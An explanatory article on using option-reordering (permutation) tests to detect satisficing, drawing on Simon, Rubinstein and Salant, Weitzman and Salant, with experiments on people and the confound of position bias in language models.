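# Search-order permutation tests for satisficing, and the confound of position bias in language models

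## What is satisficing, and why would reordering the options reveal it?

Satisficing means examining options one after another and taking the first that meets a standard. The idea comes from the American social scientist Herbert Simon, and the word is a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". The usual opposite of satisficing is maximising, which means comparing all the available options and taking the best. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) gives the example of a person searching for an apartment who stops looking when one is good enough. A maximiser would view every apartment on offer before deciding.

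If the viewings had come in another order, the first person might have chosen a different apartment, while a maximiser with a single favourite would have chosen the same one. An experimenter can therefore test for satisficing by presenting the same options in several orders and comparing the choices. This is a permutation test, though statisticians use that name for a different procedure. The results are hard to interpret for large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, because some of them favour options near the start or end of a list for reasons that may be unrelated to stopping early.

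### Simon's account

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon set out to replace the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows his surroundings well, has stable preferences and can calculate which course of action will best satisfy them. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such calculations in choices of any complexity, and he proposed several simplifications to bring the theory closer to what they can do. One was to rate pay-offs, the values a chooser puts on outcomes, as either satisfactory or unsatisfactory instead of on a finely graded scale. The boundary between the two is the aspiration level, a term he took from psychology.

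Simon's example was the sale of a house. The owner regards $15,000 as an acceptable price and anything less as unsatisfactory. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are both acceptable, and any sensible seller would prefer $25,000, but Simon pointed out, among other things, that the seller may never have both offers at once. Buyers can arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each offer before hearing the next.

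He drew his rule for sequential choice from cases like this: people who examine alternatives in turn take the first one they find satisfactory. The word "satisficing" does not occur in the 1955 paper; Simon introduced it a year later. He stated the rule most compactly in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), where he described a chooser who forms an aspiration about how good an alternative to expect and who, on finding one that meets it, "would terminate the search and choose that alternative".

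The rule is attractive because it saves so much work. A chess player who follows it looks for a good move, not necessarily the best one. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. When he tried a procedure of this kind on two middle-game positions, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines in each.

A chooser who stops early may still be optimising. In an appendix to the 1955 paper, Simon worked out the best acceptance price for the house on any given day. It equals the price the seller can expect to get by refusing today and setting the best acceptance prices from then on. A seller who had calculated that figure would also take the first offer above it, and an onlooker could not tell this seller from one who had picked a round number. But calculating it requires nearly complete knowledge of how likely each future offer is. Simon's more ordinary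 seller starts with a high acceptance price and adjusts it as offers come in.

Whether an agent optimises or settles also matters in the design of artificial agents, because of Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of test scores, which become less useful as a measure of ability the more people teach to the test. An AI system that maximises an imperfect objective runs into the same problem. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig, therefore works on agents that fulfil constraints, called aspirations, without maximising anything. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* describes the team's approach as only roughly related to satisficing, so a reordering test would not check such designs directly. The test checks the narrower claim that a given system takes the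 first acceptable option it comes to.

### Five options in three orders

Suppose a satisficer examines five options in list order, with values A = 9, B = 7, C = 5, D = 3 and E = 1. The aspiration level is fixed at 6, so only A and B are acceptable.

In the order A-B-C-D-E, the satisficer looks at A first and takes it, because its value of 9 is at least 6. In B-A-C-D-E, it takes B, whose value of 7 is also at least 6, and never examines A. In E-D-C-B-A, it rejects E, D and C, whose values of 1, 3 and 5 are below 6, and then takes B without reaching A. The maximiser compares all five values in every order and takes A.

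| Presentation order | Options the satisficer examines | Satisficer takes | Maximiser takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C-D-E | A | A | A |
| B-A-C-D-E | B | B | A |
| E-D-C-B-A | E, D, C, B | B | A |

The simplest version of the test is to show the same options in at least two orders and see whether the choice changes. A maximiser with one best option chooses it in every order, but a satisficer with two or more acceptable options may change its choice, because it takes the first acceptable one it meets.

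The test requires one best option. If A and B were both worth 9, a perfect maximiser who broke ties by taking the earlier one would switch between them as the order changed. Simon's satisficer would behave in much the same way, since with only two grades of pay-off A and B are tied. Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A Model of Choice from Lists*, studied choosers who meet their alternatives as a list, including those who take the first or the last of several equally good options.

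An unchanged answer does not rule out satisficing. If the aspiration level is raised to 8, only A is acceptable, so the satisficer takes A in all three orders, as the maximiser does. The level may also change during the search. Simon expected aspirations to rise when satisfactory alternatives are easy to find and to fall when they are scarce. If the original level in the example dropped by one point after each rejection, it would be 4 by the time a satisficer searching in the order E-D-C-B-A reached C, and the satisficer would take C.

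### Presentation order and inspection order

The example assumed that the satisficer starts at the top of the list and works down. But the order in which the experimenter lists the options (the presentation order) may differ from the order in which the chooser examines them (the inspection order). Simon had already noticed this problem. When someone sells a house, the order in which buyers arrive fixes the sequence, so "the first satisfactory offer" has a precise meaning. In chess, he admitted, no theory predicted which moves a player would consider first, so it was very hard to predict which satisfactory move the player would choose.

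People do not always search options in the order they are displayed. In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin ran laboratory experiments in which people chose among sums of money written as arithmetic problems. Some participants searched from the top of the screen down, and others did not. Those who searched downwards did poorly when the good options were at the bottom.

In the five-option example, a satisficer who reads from the bottom up takes B from A-B-C-D-E, then A from each of the other two lists. This reverses the pattern in the table, although the rule and the aspiration level are the same. A satisficer who always inspects the options alphabetically, regardless of their position, takes A every time and looks like a maximiser. Caplin and colleagues note in a footnote that satisficing has testable implications for choice data only if we assume that the search order never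 changes. A permutation test needs a comparable assumption about how the inspection order follows the list, and an experimenter who sees only the final choices cannot verify it directly.

### The difficulty with position bias

An order effect is a change in the chosen option caused by reordering the options. A chooser who gives different answers to the same list in the same order is merely inconsistent. Order effects can come from early stopping or from position bias, which is a tendency to favour an option because of its place in the list, whatever its content.

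The simplest case is a chooser that always takes the first option. It takes A, B and E from the three lists. Its answer changes with the order, as the satisficer's does, but it applies no standard. Here the third list distinguishes the two, because E is worth 1 and no satisficer with an aspiration level of 6 would accept it.

A milder bias is harder to detect. A chooser might examine all five options and take the one with the highest score, but score whatever comes first 3 points too high and whatever comes last 3 points too low. In A-B-C-D-E, A scores 12 and wins. In B-A-C-D-E, B scores 10 and beats A's 9. In E-D-C-B-A, E scores 4 and A drops to 6, so B wins with 7. The answers are A, B, B, the same as the satisficer's, even though this chooser never stopped early. A fourth order, C-B-A-D-E, would distinguish the two, because the satisficer takes B and the biased scorer takes A. But an experimenter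 rarely knows the size and shape of a bias beforehand, and a different bias could match the satisficer in all four orders.

Position bias in language models varies by model and task. *PerSo* (2026), a study of how models judge persuasion, presented pairs of persuaders in random order and counted how often each model picked the first. Twelve of 15 models did so between 45% and 58% of the time, which is close to balance, while the other three leaned towards the second. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports low position bias for most models across 48 display positions, and a stronger bias in the human participants. The bias can appear stronger in long lists. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models' answers drifted towards earlier places as the number of candidates grew, though the correct answers were spread evenly. Experimenters therefore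 need to measure position bias in each test rather than assume it is present or absent.

### How a language model reads a list

A person who stops halfway down a list has not seen the rest. A standard language model that receives a list in its prompt, the text it has to respond to, processes the whole list before it starts to answer. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Tokens to Layers* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the two stages that follow. In the first, called prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, and it must finish them before it produces the first token of its answer. In the second, called decode, it generates the rest one token at a time, each depending on those before it.

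If the prompt lists the options as B-A-C-D-E, the model has processed all five before it writes anything. It cannot stop at B the way a seller can accept one offer without hearing the rest.

The order of the list still affects the model's computation, even when the options are the same. In the usual design, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. If B comes first and A second, the model can use B when it processes A, but not A when it processes B. Tokens after the list can draw on all five options.

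Decision models show order effects even though they cannot leave the end of a list unread. They take a question with a set of options and return a probability for each option in a single pass, with no written reasoning in between. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) tested ten of these models, rearranging each list so that every option appeared once in every position. All ten changed some of their answers. On a set of difficult knowledge questions, the models lost between 13.5% and 64.2% of their average accuracy when an answer counted only if it was right in every order tested. A changed answer cannot settle whether some process inside the pass might still amount to early stopping.

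Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes such reasoning models as generating and comparing several outcomes before selecting a final answer. The written reasoning can have its own inspection order. Given the options in the order B-A-C-D-E and a request for something worth at least 6, a model might write that B meets the requirement and answer B without mentioning A. The written reasoning would then appear to follow Simon's rule, although the model had already processed A during prefill.

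An agent, a model that acts through tools such as a web browser, is more like the house seller when it has to find the options itself. If each of the five options is on a separate page and the agent stops after the second, the other three never enter its prompt.

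## What does each way of choosing predict when the options are reordered?

Economists usually describe choice as choice from a set. A set has no order, so A-B and B-A are the same problem and an order effect cannot arise. Rubinstein and Salant replaced sets with lists, which they define as finite sequences of distinct options. In their model, a choice function picks one option from every possible list, and it may pick A from one list and B from another list of the same options.

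This allows almost any behaviour, including always taking the third option. Rubinstein and Salant therefore asked which choice functions satisfy two simple conditions, or axioms.

### Two axioms and a theorem

Partition independence requires a chooser to pick the same option from a whole list as it would by splitting the list into two parts, picking a winner from each, and then choosing between the winners in their original order. If f is the choice function and L₁ and L₂ are the two parts, then f(L₁, L₂) = f(f(L₁), f(L₂)).

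The satisficer in the five-option example (A = 9, B = 7, C = 5, D = 3, E = 1, aspiration level 6) meets this condition. It chooses B from the full list, E-D-C-B-A. If we split the list after D, the first part, E-D, contains no acceptable option, and Rubinstein and Salant assume that a satisficer then takes the last option, D. It chooses B from the second part, C-B-A, and B again from the pair formed by those two choices, D-B.

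The other axiom, list independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the choice to stay the same when an unchosen option is deleted. The satisficer also meets this condition. Deleting A, C, D or E from E-D-C-B-A leaves B as the first acceptable option.

A chooser that is reluctant to replace its current favourite can violate the axiom. Suppose it reads the whole list in order and switches only when a new option is worth over 3 points more than its favourite. Given E-D-C-B-A, it starts with E, switches to C, rejects B and ends with A. Without C, it switches from E to B and stays there, because A is only 2 points better. Removing C, which it did not choose, therefore changes its choice from A to B.

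Rubinstein and Salant proved that the two axioms are equivalent. One direction is easy to see. If deleting unchosen options never changes the choice, the winner of the whole list must also win its own part and the final comparison, because each of those is the whole list with some unchosen options removed.

Rubinstein and Salant's main theorem describes every choice function that satisfies the axioms. Each one ranks the options, with ties allowed, and takes the highest-ranked option on the list. If several options tie for the top, it takes either the first or the last of them, and which of the two it takes is fixed for each group of equally ranked options. They compare this to an employer who grades all the candidates and hires the one with the highest grade, using the order of application or interview to settle ties.

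The proof also gives a way to recover the ranking, which is to show the chooser every pair of options in both orders. A chooser that takes A from both A-B and B-A ranks A higher. If it takes the first option in both lists, or the second in both, it ranks the two equally and breaks the tie in favour of that position. Five options make ten pairs and so twenty lists. If the axioms hold, the choices from those lists determine the choice from every longer list.

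### A maximiser with two grades

Rubinstein and Salant's satisficer fits the theorem with a ranking of only two grades, acceptable and unacceptable. It chooses the first acceptable option, or the last option on the list if none is acceptable. Formally, a satisficer is a maximiser that is indifferent between acceptable options and uses their order to break the tie.

In the five-option example, the satisficer takes whichever of A and B comes first. It takes A or B over C, D or E in either order, and it takes the second of any two options from C, D and E. A maximiser with the same values picks the better option from each of the ten pairs, regardless of order.

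An order effect between A and B is therefore evidence that the chooser treats them as equals and favours the earlier one, but it does not show how the chooser reached its answer. A chooser that read all five options, marked each as a pass or a fail and then reported the first pass would make the same choices as one that stopped at the first pass.

The same theorem covers a chooser that always takes the first option, which it treats as one that ranks all options equally. An experimenter who does not know the aspiration level cannot distinguish this chooser from a satisficer whose standard is so low that every option meets it. The experimenter has evidence of a standard only when the chooser passes over an early option for a later one.

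### When nothing is acceptable

Suppose the aspiration level rises to 10, so that all five options fall short. Simon's rule of taking the first satisfactory option then gives no answer, and later authors have extended the rule in different ways. Papi (2013), in *Satisficing and Maximizing Consumers in a Monopolistic Screening Model*, lists three possibilities: the chooser may postpone the decision, take the best option it found or take the last one. These possibilities lead to different predictions about what happens when the options are reordered.

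| Presentation order | Takes the last | Goes back to the best | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C-D-E | E | A | nothing |
| B-A-C-D-E | E | A | nothing |
| E-D-C-B-A | A | A | nothing |

When no option meets its standard, a satisficer that falls back on the last option always chooses from the bottom of the list. An experimenter who assumed that satisficing favours early options would see this as the opposite behaviour. If the satisficer instead goes back to the best option, order has no effect and it looks like a maximiser. *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice* (Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean, 2015) uses this version. The chooser treats all acceptable options as equal but still ranks the unacceptable ones, so its ranking has more than two grades.

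*Satisficing with a variable threshold* (Kovach and Ülkü, 2020) allows the chooser to abstain. If an experiment requires an answer, the chooser can't abstain, so the experimenter has to find out what it picks when no option meets the threshold.

*Choosing on sequences* (Bhardwaj and Chatterjee, 2022) describes someone who considers only a fixed number of options, takes the first that exceeds a threshold, and otherwise takes the best of those considered. With a span of three and a threshold of 6, this person takes C from the list E-D-C-B-A, even though C is unacceptable and the two options after it are acceptable.

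### Choices under random orders

Suppose an experimenter shuffles n options, of which k ≥ 1 are acceptable, so that every order is equally likely. The satisficer reads from the top. How often does it choose from each slot, or place in the list?

The acceptable options occupy a random set of k slots. There are C(n, k) possible sets, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things from n. The satisficer chooses from slot j when that slot holds an acceptable option and the other k − 1 acceptable options are all among the n − j slots below it. This happens in C(n − j, k − 1) of the possible sets, so

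P(chosen slot = j) = C(n − j, k − 1) / C(n, k).

With five options, two of them acceptable, the acceptable options can occupy C(5, 2) = 10 equally likely pairs of slots. The first acceptable option is in slots 1 to 5 in 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 of these pairs, so the satisficer chooses from those slots with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. It never chooses from the last slot because at least one acceptable option always comes earlier. It chooses each acceptable option half the time, since each is equally likely to come first.

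| Acceptable options | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 | How often it takes each acceptable option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | always |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/5 |

A maximiser with one best option always chooses that option. Because the option is equally likely to be in any slot, the maximiser's chosen slots are uniformly distributed, as in the top row. A satisficer with several acceptable options varies in both the option and the slot it chooses, and favours the early slots.

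These figures assume the list is fully shuffled. Some experimenters instead rotate it, moving the top option to the bottom each time until every option has occupied every slot once. Rotating A-B-C-D-E gives five lists, and A comes before B in four of them. A satisficer that finds only A and B acceptable would therefore take A four times and B once, even though it has no preference between them. It would choose from slots 1, 1, 4, 3 and 2.

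The even split also requires the inspection order to follow the shuffled list. Aguiar and colleagues give an example with two acceptable options, a and b, and one unacceptable option, in which some inspection orders are more likely than others. The chooser inspects a before b in 3/8 of its searches, so it takes a 3/8 of the time and b 5/8 of the time, regardless of which is better.

### Cases where the test misleads

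Suppose a satisficer chooses the best option when none is acceptable. If only one option is ever acceptable, it makes the same choices as a maximiser in every list, so an experiment that records only final choices cannot tell them apart. If the satisficer instead chooses the last option when none is acceptable, the experimenter can remove the acceptable option and reorder the others. Only the satisficer's choice will then change with the order.

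A satisficer that always inspects the options in its own fixed order also gives the same answer for every list, and that answer need not be the best option. If it examines the five options in reverse alphabetical order with a level of 6, it always chooses B, as if B were its favourite. An experimenter who knows that A is worth more can tell that B isn't the best option, but one who is studying tastes and has no independent measure of value cannot.

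Variety in the pooled answers of many people is not enough to show that presentation order affects their choices. One model in *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (2024) is a population of satisficers who agree on the value of every option but differ in their aspiration levels and in the order in which they inspect the options. Their choices differ even if no individual would respond to a change in presentation order. The experimenter therefore has to compare how the same people, or randomly assigned groups, choose under different presentation orders.

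Testing too few orders can also hide early stopping. One of Rubinstein and Salant's examples is a chooser that moves down the list while the options keep improving and, at the first decline, takes the option just before it. With A best and E worst, this chooser would pass a test that used only A-B-C-D-E, B-A-C-D-E and E-D-C-B-A, because it takes A each time. But from C-E-A-B-D it takes C without reaching A.

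Aguiar and colleagues proved that satisficing can explain any pattern of choices if the inspection order can change freely, because the chooser could find every option acceptable and take whichever it saw first. To make the hypothesis testable, they assume that every option in a set has some chance of being inspected first. Then, if the chooser's choices from a set vary, it must sometimes choose each of the options it picked there from every other set that contains that option.

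For example, a chooser might alternate between b and c when those are the only options, but always take a when it is available. This contradicts the model, because alternating between b and c means that both are acceptable, so the chooser should sometimes find b before a and take it. But the argument depends on the fallback rule, which determines what the chooser does when nothing is acceptable. A satisficer that falls back on the last option could alternate between b and c because it finds neither good enough.

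Noisy evaluations can also make a maximiser appear to respond to order when it does not, even if no two options tie for the best. Suppose it estimates the values of A and B, 9 and 7, with independent, normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 2. Leaving the other options aside, it rates B above A about 24% of the time. Two showings of the list then give different answers about 36% of the time, whether or not the order has changed. To account for this noise, a test can repeat the same order and measure how often the answer changes. A satisficer with a fixed level of 6 never changes its answer on a repeat, but it changes half the time between two randomly chosen orders.

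A satisficer may also be noisy. Kovach and Ülkü study a satisficer that draws a new threshold at random before each search. If the threshold is equally likely to be 6 or 8, this satisficer takes A and B equally often when the order is B-A-C-D-E, but always takes A when the order is A-B-C-D-E. Disagreement between repeats therefore doesn't prove that a chooser is maximising. The experimenter has to compare how often the chooser takes each option under each order.

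A chooser can stop early without having a standard for what is good enough. In *A model of stochastic choice from lists*, the chooser looks at the first k options, where k varies at random, and then chooses among them. If k is always 2 and the chooser takes the better of the two, it takes A from B-A-C-D-E but D from E-D-C-B-A.

### Stopping early because looking is costly

The maximisers so far have spent no time or money examining options. When each inspection takes time or money, examining every option may not be the best policy. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) solved a general version of this problem. A searcher faces closed boxes containing unknown rewards. She pays to open each box, may stop at any time and keeps the best reward she has found.

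If the boxes are alike beforehand, the solution is a single cutoff, called the reservation price or reservation value. She searches until she finds a reward above it. Leaving aside delays, the reservation value z solves

E[max(X − z, 0)] = c,

where X is the unknown value of the next option and c is the cost of inspecting it. The left side is the average improvement from one more inspection when the searcher already has an option worth z. An option worth less than z adds nothing, because she keeps the one she has.

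Suppose that values are uniform between 0 and 1 and each inspection subtracts 0.02 from the payoff. The average improvement over z is (1 − z)²/2. Setting this equal to 0.02 gives (1 − z)² = 0.04, so z = 0.8. With 0.8 in hand, the next option is better 20% of the time, by 0.1 on average, so the expected gain is 0.02. With 0.7 in hand, the expected gain is 0.045, so she should inspect another option. With 0.9, it is only 0.005, so she should stop.

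The cutoff is the same however many options remain. If her best option so far is below 0.8, one more inspection is worthwhile even if she stops right after it, so she should continue. If it is above 0.8, one more inspection isn't worthwhile, and later ones would gain no more, because her best option so far can only improve.

With five options, this searcher inspects 3.36 on average. The option she chooses is worth 0.824 on average, against 0.833 for someone who inspects all five. But her average after inspection costs is higher, at 0.756 against 0.733.

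An optimal searcher who faces search costs also shows an order effect. If two options are worth 0.85 and 0.95, she takes whichever she finds first. If no option exceeds 0.8, she goes back to the best one. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.8 and the same fallback would make the same choices, so a permutation test cannot distinguish satisficing from optimal costly search.

Varying the inspection cost can help distinguish optimal search from satisficing. The optimal cutoff falls from 0.9 to 0.6 when the cost of an inspection rises from 0.005 to 0.08, while a satisficer with a fixed standard would keep the same cutoff. But Simon's satisficers can adjust their aspirations, so a cutoff that moves in the right direction is only weak evidence of optimal search. The exact value of the cutoff is more informative, provided the experimenter knows the chooser's costs and expectations.

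Optimal search can also remove the order effect. When the boxes differ, Weitzman gives each its own reservation price, and the searcher opens the one with the highest price first. In his example, a firm can develop either of two technologies, alpha and omega. Alpha costs 15 and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. Omega takes longer and has the lower expected value on its own, but the whole search has an expected value of 56.3 if the firm tries omega first and 55.9 if it starts with alpha. A searcher who can tell the options apart before inspecting them may therefore follow this ranking and ignore the order of the list.

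Weitzman's result assumes that the searcher knows the probabilities beforehand and learns nothing from one box about the others. He warned that the rule does not readily extend to problems without these assumptions. A searcher who is still learning what a good option looks like may not have a constant cutoff.

### Order effects and limited memory

Weitzman's searcher pays to inspect each option and remembers everything it has seen. Salant (2011), in *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, studied choosers with limited memory. He modelled the chooser as an automaton, a machine that reads a list one option at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Its state is its only record of the options it has already read. At each option, it either stops and chooses or reads on, in the same state or a new one. Salant measured the complexity of a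 choice rule by the smallest number of states an automaton needs to carry it out.

An automaton that satisfices needs only one state, "not satisfied yet". It stops at the first acceptable option. If none is acceptable, it takes the last option, because going back to the best rejected one would require storing it. Salant proved that the one-state rules are exactly the satisficing rules that take the last option when nothing is acceptable.

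A maximiser has to remember the best option so far. With n possible options it needs n − 1 states, or four states for five options. It needs no separate state for the best possible option, because it can stop as soon as it sees that option. The worst option can share the starting state, because any other option would replace it.

Salant then proved that any rule simpler than utility maximisation displays framing effects, meaning that its choices depend on how the options are presented. For any such rule, the order of at least one pair of options affects the choice. A rule that ignored the order of every pair could not stop immediately after A and also immediately after B, because it would then choose A from A-B and B from B-A. Nor could it enter the same state after A as after B, because that state would not record which option had appeared. It would therefore need a separate state for every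 option except possibly one, which is already as many as a maximiser needs.

Maximising is not the only rule whose choices are unaffected by order. For example, a guest might always take the second-best item to seem polite. Salant showed that such rules need more states than maximising does. In his model, maximising is therefore the simplest way to avoid order effects, and a chooser with less memory than maximising requires cannot avoid them.

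Salant also worked out how a chooser with few states should use them to maximize expected utility. He assumed that a random process draws the options one by one and may end the list after any of them. The best rule is what he calls a history-dependent satisficing procedure. The chooser starts with an aspiration level and remembers only a few "pivotal" options. When it meets a pivotal option better than any it has remembered so far, it keeps that option in reserve and raises the level. It stops at any other option that exceeds the current level. If the list runs out, it takes the better of the last option and the one in reserve.

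Take a two-state version with an initial level of 6, in which C is pivotal and raises the level to 8. These levels are only for illustration. With A unavailable, the same chooser treats B differently in three places:

| Presentation order | What happens | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| B-C-D-E | B exceeds 6, so the chooser stops | B |
| C-B-D-E | C raises the level to 8, so B falls short; at the end C beats E | C |
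| C-D-E-B | C raises the level to 8; at the end B beats C | B |

The chooser picks B when it is first or last but not when it is second, although B's value never changes. This is both a primacy effect and a recency effect. In Salant's model, such effects arise from making the best use of limited memory, without any built-in attraction to the ends of the list. With the list C-B-D-E, the chooser reads every option and still misses the best one.

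Salant's measure counts only states, not the effort of finding the next option, which Weitzman's result depends on. Salant left the interaction between states and search effort for later work.

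## Does an order effect show satisficing in people?

People often answer differently when a researcher reorders the options, but this does not show that they were satisficing. Mark Dean, who co-wrote *Search and Satisficing*, explains why in his lecture notes. If people always inspect the options in the same order, satisficing predicts the same choices as maximising. If the inspection order varies from one choice to the next and nobody observes it, satisficing can explain any choices.

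### Two short proofs

Dean's satisficer is a car buyer who takes the first car that meets her needs and, if none does, goes back for the best one. If she always inspects cars in the same order, we can rank the acceptable cars in that order and the unacceptable ones below them, from best to worst. She always buys the highest-ranked car on the lot, so a maximiser with this ranking would make the same choices.

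This is why, in the five-option example, the satisficer who inspected the options in reverse alphabetical order seemed to like B best. Conversely, any maximiser makes the same choices as a satisficer who accepts everything and inspects the options from favourite to least favourite.

When the inspection order varies and the researcher can't observe it, satisficing could explain any record of choices, as Aguiar and colleagues argue. The person might accept every option and take whichever one they see first.

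A permutation test assumes that people inspect options in the order listed. To check this, researchers need a record of what people looked at before they chose.

### Choosing among sums

Caplin and colleagues wanted a task in which they knew the best option but participants had to work to find it. They gave students at New York University lists of dollar amounts written out in words, such as "four plus eight minus four". A list had 10, 20 or 40 options, and each option involved three or seven additions and subtractions, which made six treatments. The amounts averaged about $4 and could not exceed $35. Every round began with a $0 option already selected, so participants had a reason to switch.

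In the first experiment, 22 students received money only for their final choices and had no time limit. They missed the largest amount in 38% of rounds and lost $3.12 a round on average. They missed it in 7% of rounds with ten simple sums and 65% of rounds with forty complicated ones. The students could have made these mistakes because they stopped early or because they read everything and miscalculated.

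The second experiment, with 76 students, recorded how their choices developed. Participants could select any option and change their selection at any time. The computer picked a random moment in a two-minute window, and the option a participant had selected at that moment became their choice for the round. Two rounds counted for payment. Since participants did not know the moment in advance, they had a financial incentive to always have the best option they had found so far selected. They could also submit an answer early, which fixed it for the rest of the window.

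Satisficing implies two conditions on such a record:

1. Each new selection is worth at least as much as the one before it, because a person who examines options one at a time switches only for something better.
2. There is some level such that the person stops searching once the selected option exceeds it, and continues otherwise.

A participant violates the first condition by selecting 3, then 1, then 4. A participant violates the second by stopping at 8 on one list when a 10 is still available, but moving from 8 to 10 on another list, because no fixed level fits both decisions.

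Most participants nearly met the first condition. For almost 70% of them, over 90% of switches were consistent with it. Caplin and colleagues simulated participants who switched at random, and 68 of the 76 students were more consistent than 95% of their simulated counterparts.

For these 68, they estimated one aspiration level per treatment, allowing for a random error with a standard deviation of $1 in each decision to stop or continue searching. The last column of the table gives the share of all participants' decisions that fit the estimated level. If people stopped at random, the share would be 50%.

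| Options | Operations per sum | Missed the best option | Estimated aspiration level | Decisions that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 11% | $9.54 | 90% |
| 10 | 7 | 47% | $6.36 | 81% |
| 20 | 3 | 26% | $11.18 | 87% |
| 20 | 7 | 59% | $9.95 | 78% |
| 40 | 3 | 38% | $15.54 | 82% |
| 40 | 7 | 81% | $10.84 | 78% |

Participants accepted lower values when the sums were harder and held out for higher values when the list was longer. The optimal search rule from the previous section predicts the first pattern but not the second, since its cutoff does not depend on the number of options. The payment scheme also made late discoveries less likely to count, so an optimal searcher would have lowered the cutoff as a round went on. Caplin and colleagues found no evidence that participants did so. They suggest that people may satisfice because, as Simon argued, it works well enough as a rule of thumb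 in many settings.

The estimated levels also suggest that a permutation test could have missed much of this satisficing. A list of ten simple sums would contain about one option above the estimated level of $9.54 on average, given how the experimenters drew the amounts. Reordering a list with one acceptable option does not change a satisficer's choice. A list of forty complicated sums would contain between two and three options above the level for that treatment, so an order effect would be easier to find.

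### Other explanations for the missed sums

Participants whose first selection had a high value stopped quickly, and those who switched most often took longest. Neither pattern would appear if participants had set themselves a fixed search time and then taken the best option they had found.

Participants might also have read the whole list and made arithmetic errors. Caplin and colleagues fitted a model in which the chooser sees every option's value with random error. For forty simple sums, the errors needed to explain the choices had a standard deviation of $3.54, nearly as large as the value of the average option. Even so, the model predicted that participants would miss the best of forty complicated sums 44% of the time, but they missed it 81% of the time. The model also predicted more switches to worse options than participants made.

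This is good evidence against a model in which people read every option and make random errors. But the errors in that model did not depend on an option's place in the list, so Caplin and colleagues did not test a chooser who reads everything and overrates the options near the top.

### Where people started reading

The selections also gave some information about the order in which participants inspected the options. Options selected later in a round tended to be further down the screen, and 53% of participants followed this pattern closely enough for Caplin and colleagues to classify them as reading from top to bottom. These participants did poorly when the best option was far down the list. Among the others, the estimated effect of the best option's position was a third as large and not statistically significant.

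We would expect this order effect from early stopping, and it was clearest in the people who read in list order. But the classification of people as list-order readers is approximate. Someone who reads strictly from top to bottom and selects the tenth option must have examined the first nine, so the tenth should be worth more than any of them. The top-to-bottom readers violated this requirement about 8% of the time with simple sums and about 42% of the time with complicated ones, which suggests that they skipped some options when the sums were complicated.

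Other participants searched in order of the sums' difficulty. In a further experiment, 21 students chose from lists of 20 options that each involved between one and nine operations. Eight tended to move both down the screen and from simple sums to complicated ones, and three tended to move only from simple to complicated. *Enhanced Choice Experiments* (Caplin and Dean, 2010) reports that people who begin with simpler options miss the best one when it is complicated, even if it is high on the list. So moving the best option to the top would not necessarily help them find it.

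A record of selections omits every option that a participant examined and rejected. A student who selected $12, worked out five smaller sums and then gave up would leave the same record as one who stopped at $12. Eye tracking gives a fuller record of what participants examined.

### Choosing a snack in three seconds

Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, tracked the eye movements of 41 students at the California Institute of Technology. The students fasted for three hours, rated 70 snacks from −5 to 5, and then had three seconds per trial to choose from pictures of 4, 9 or 16 snacks. Afterwards the experimenters drew one trial at random, and for the next half hour students could eat only the snack they had chosen in that trial.

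The study compared three rules for when people stop looking at new items:

- **Full search:** they look at as many items as time allows.
- **Satisficing:** they stop at the first item that reaches their aspiration level, or when time runs out.
- **Hybrid:** after each new item they stop with some probability, which rises with the time elapsed and with the value of the best item so far.

Under all three rules, people should choose well among the items they have seen, and they did. They picked the best snack they had seen 76% of the time with 4 snacks, 73% with 9 and 69% with 16, whereas choosing at random among the seen snacks would have given about 30%, 20% and 18%. But with 16 snacks, they looked at only 5.5 on average, and their initial search missed the best of the 16 in over half of the trials.

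The evidence on stopping did not fit satisficing. A satisficer should almost never stop at a snack below the aspiration level and always stop at one above it. Instead, the probability of stopping rose gradually with the snack's value and never exceeded 50%, even when Reutskaja and colleagues counted only looks that ended in the first two seconds, before time had run out.

Pooling the 41 students could explain some of the gradual rise. If their aspiration levels differed, each could stop abruptly while the average curve rose smoothly. The 50% ceiling is harder to explain this way, because a snack with the highest possible rating should satisfy almost anyone whose standard can be met.

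Full search also failed, because people became steadily more likely to stop as they saw more items, with no sudden jump at the end. The hybrid rule matched both gradual patterns. A calibrated version also reproduced the number of looks and the quality of choices fairly well, though its simulated choices among four snacks were about 300 milliseconds too fast. But the hybrid rule had an advantage in this comparison, because Reutskaja and colleagues treat the other two rules as special cases of it.

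A snack's position on the screen separately affected how likely participants were to choose it. Before each trial, participants had to look at a cross in the centre of the screen. When there were nine snacks, the middle one then appeared where they were already looking, and it received about 95% of first looks. Participants were almost 60% more likely to choose it than a similar snack elsewhere. Since the computer placed the snacks at random, the middle one was no better on average.

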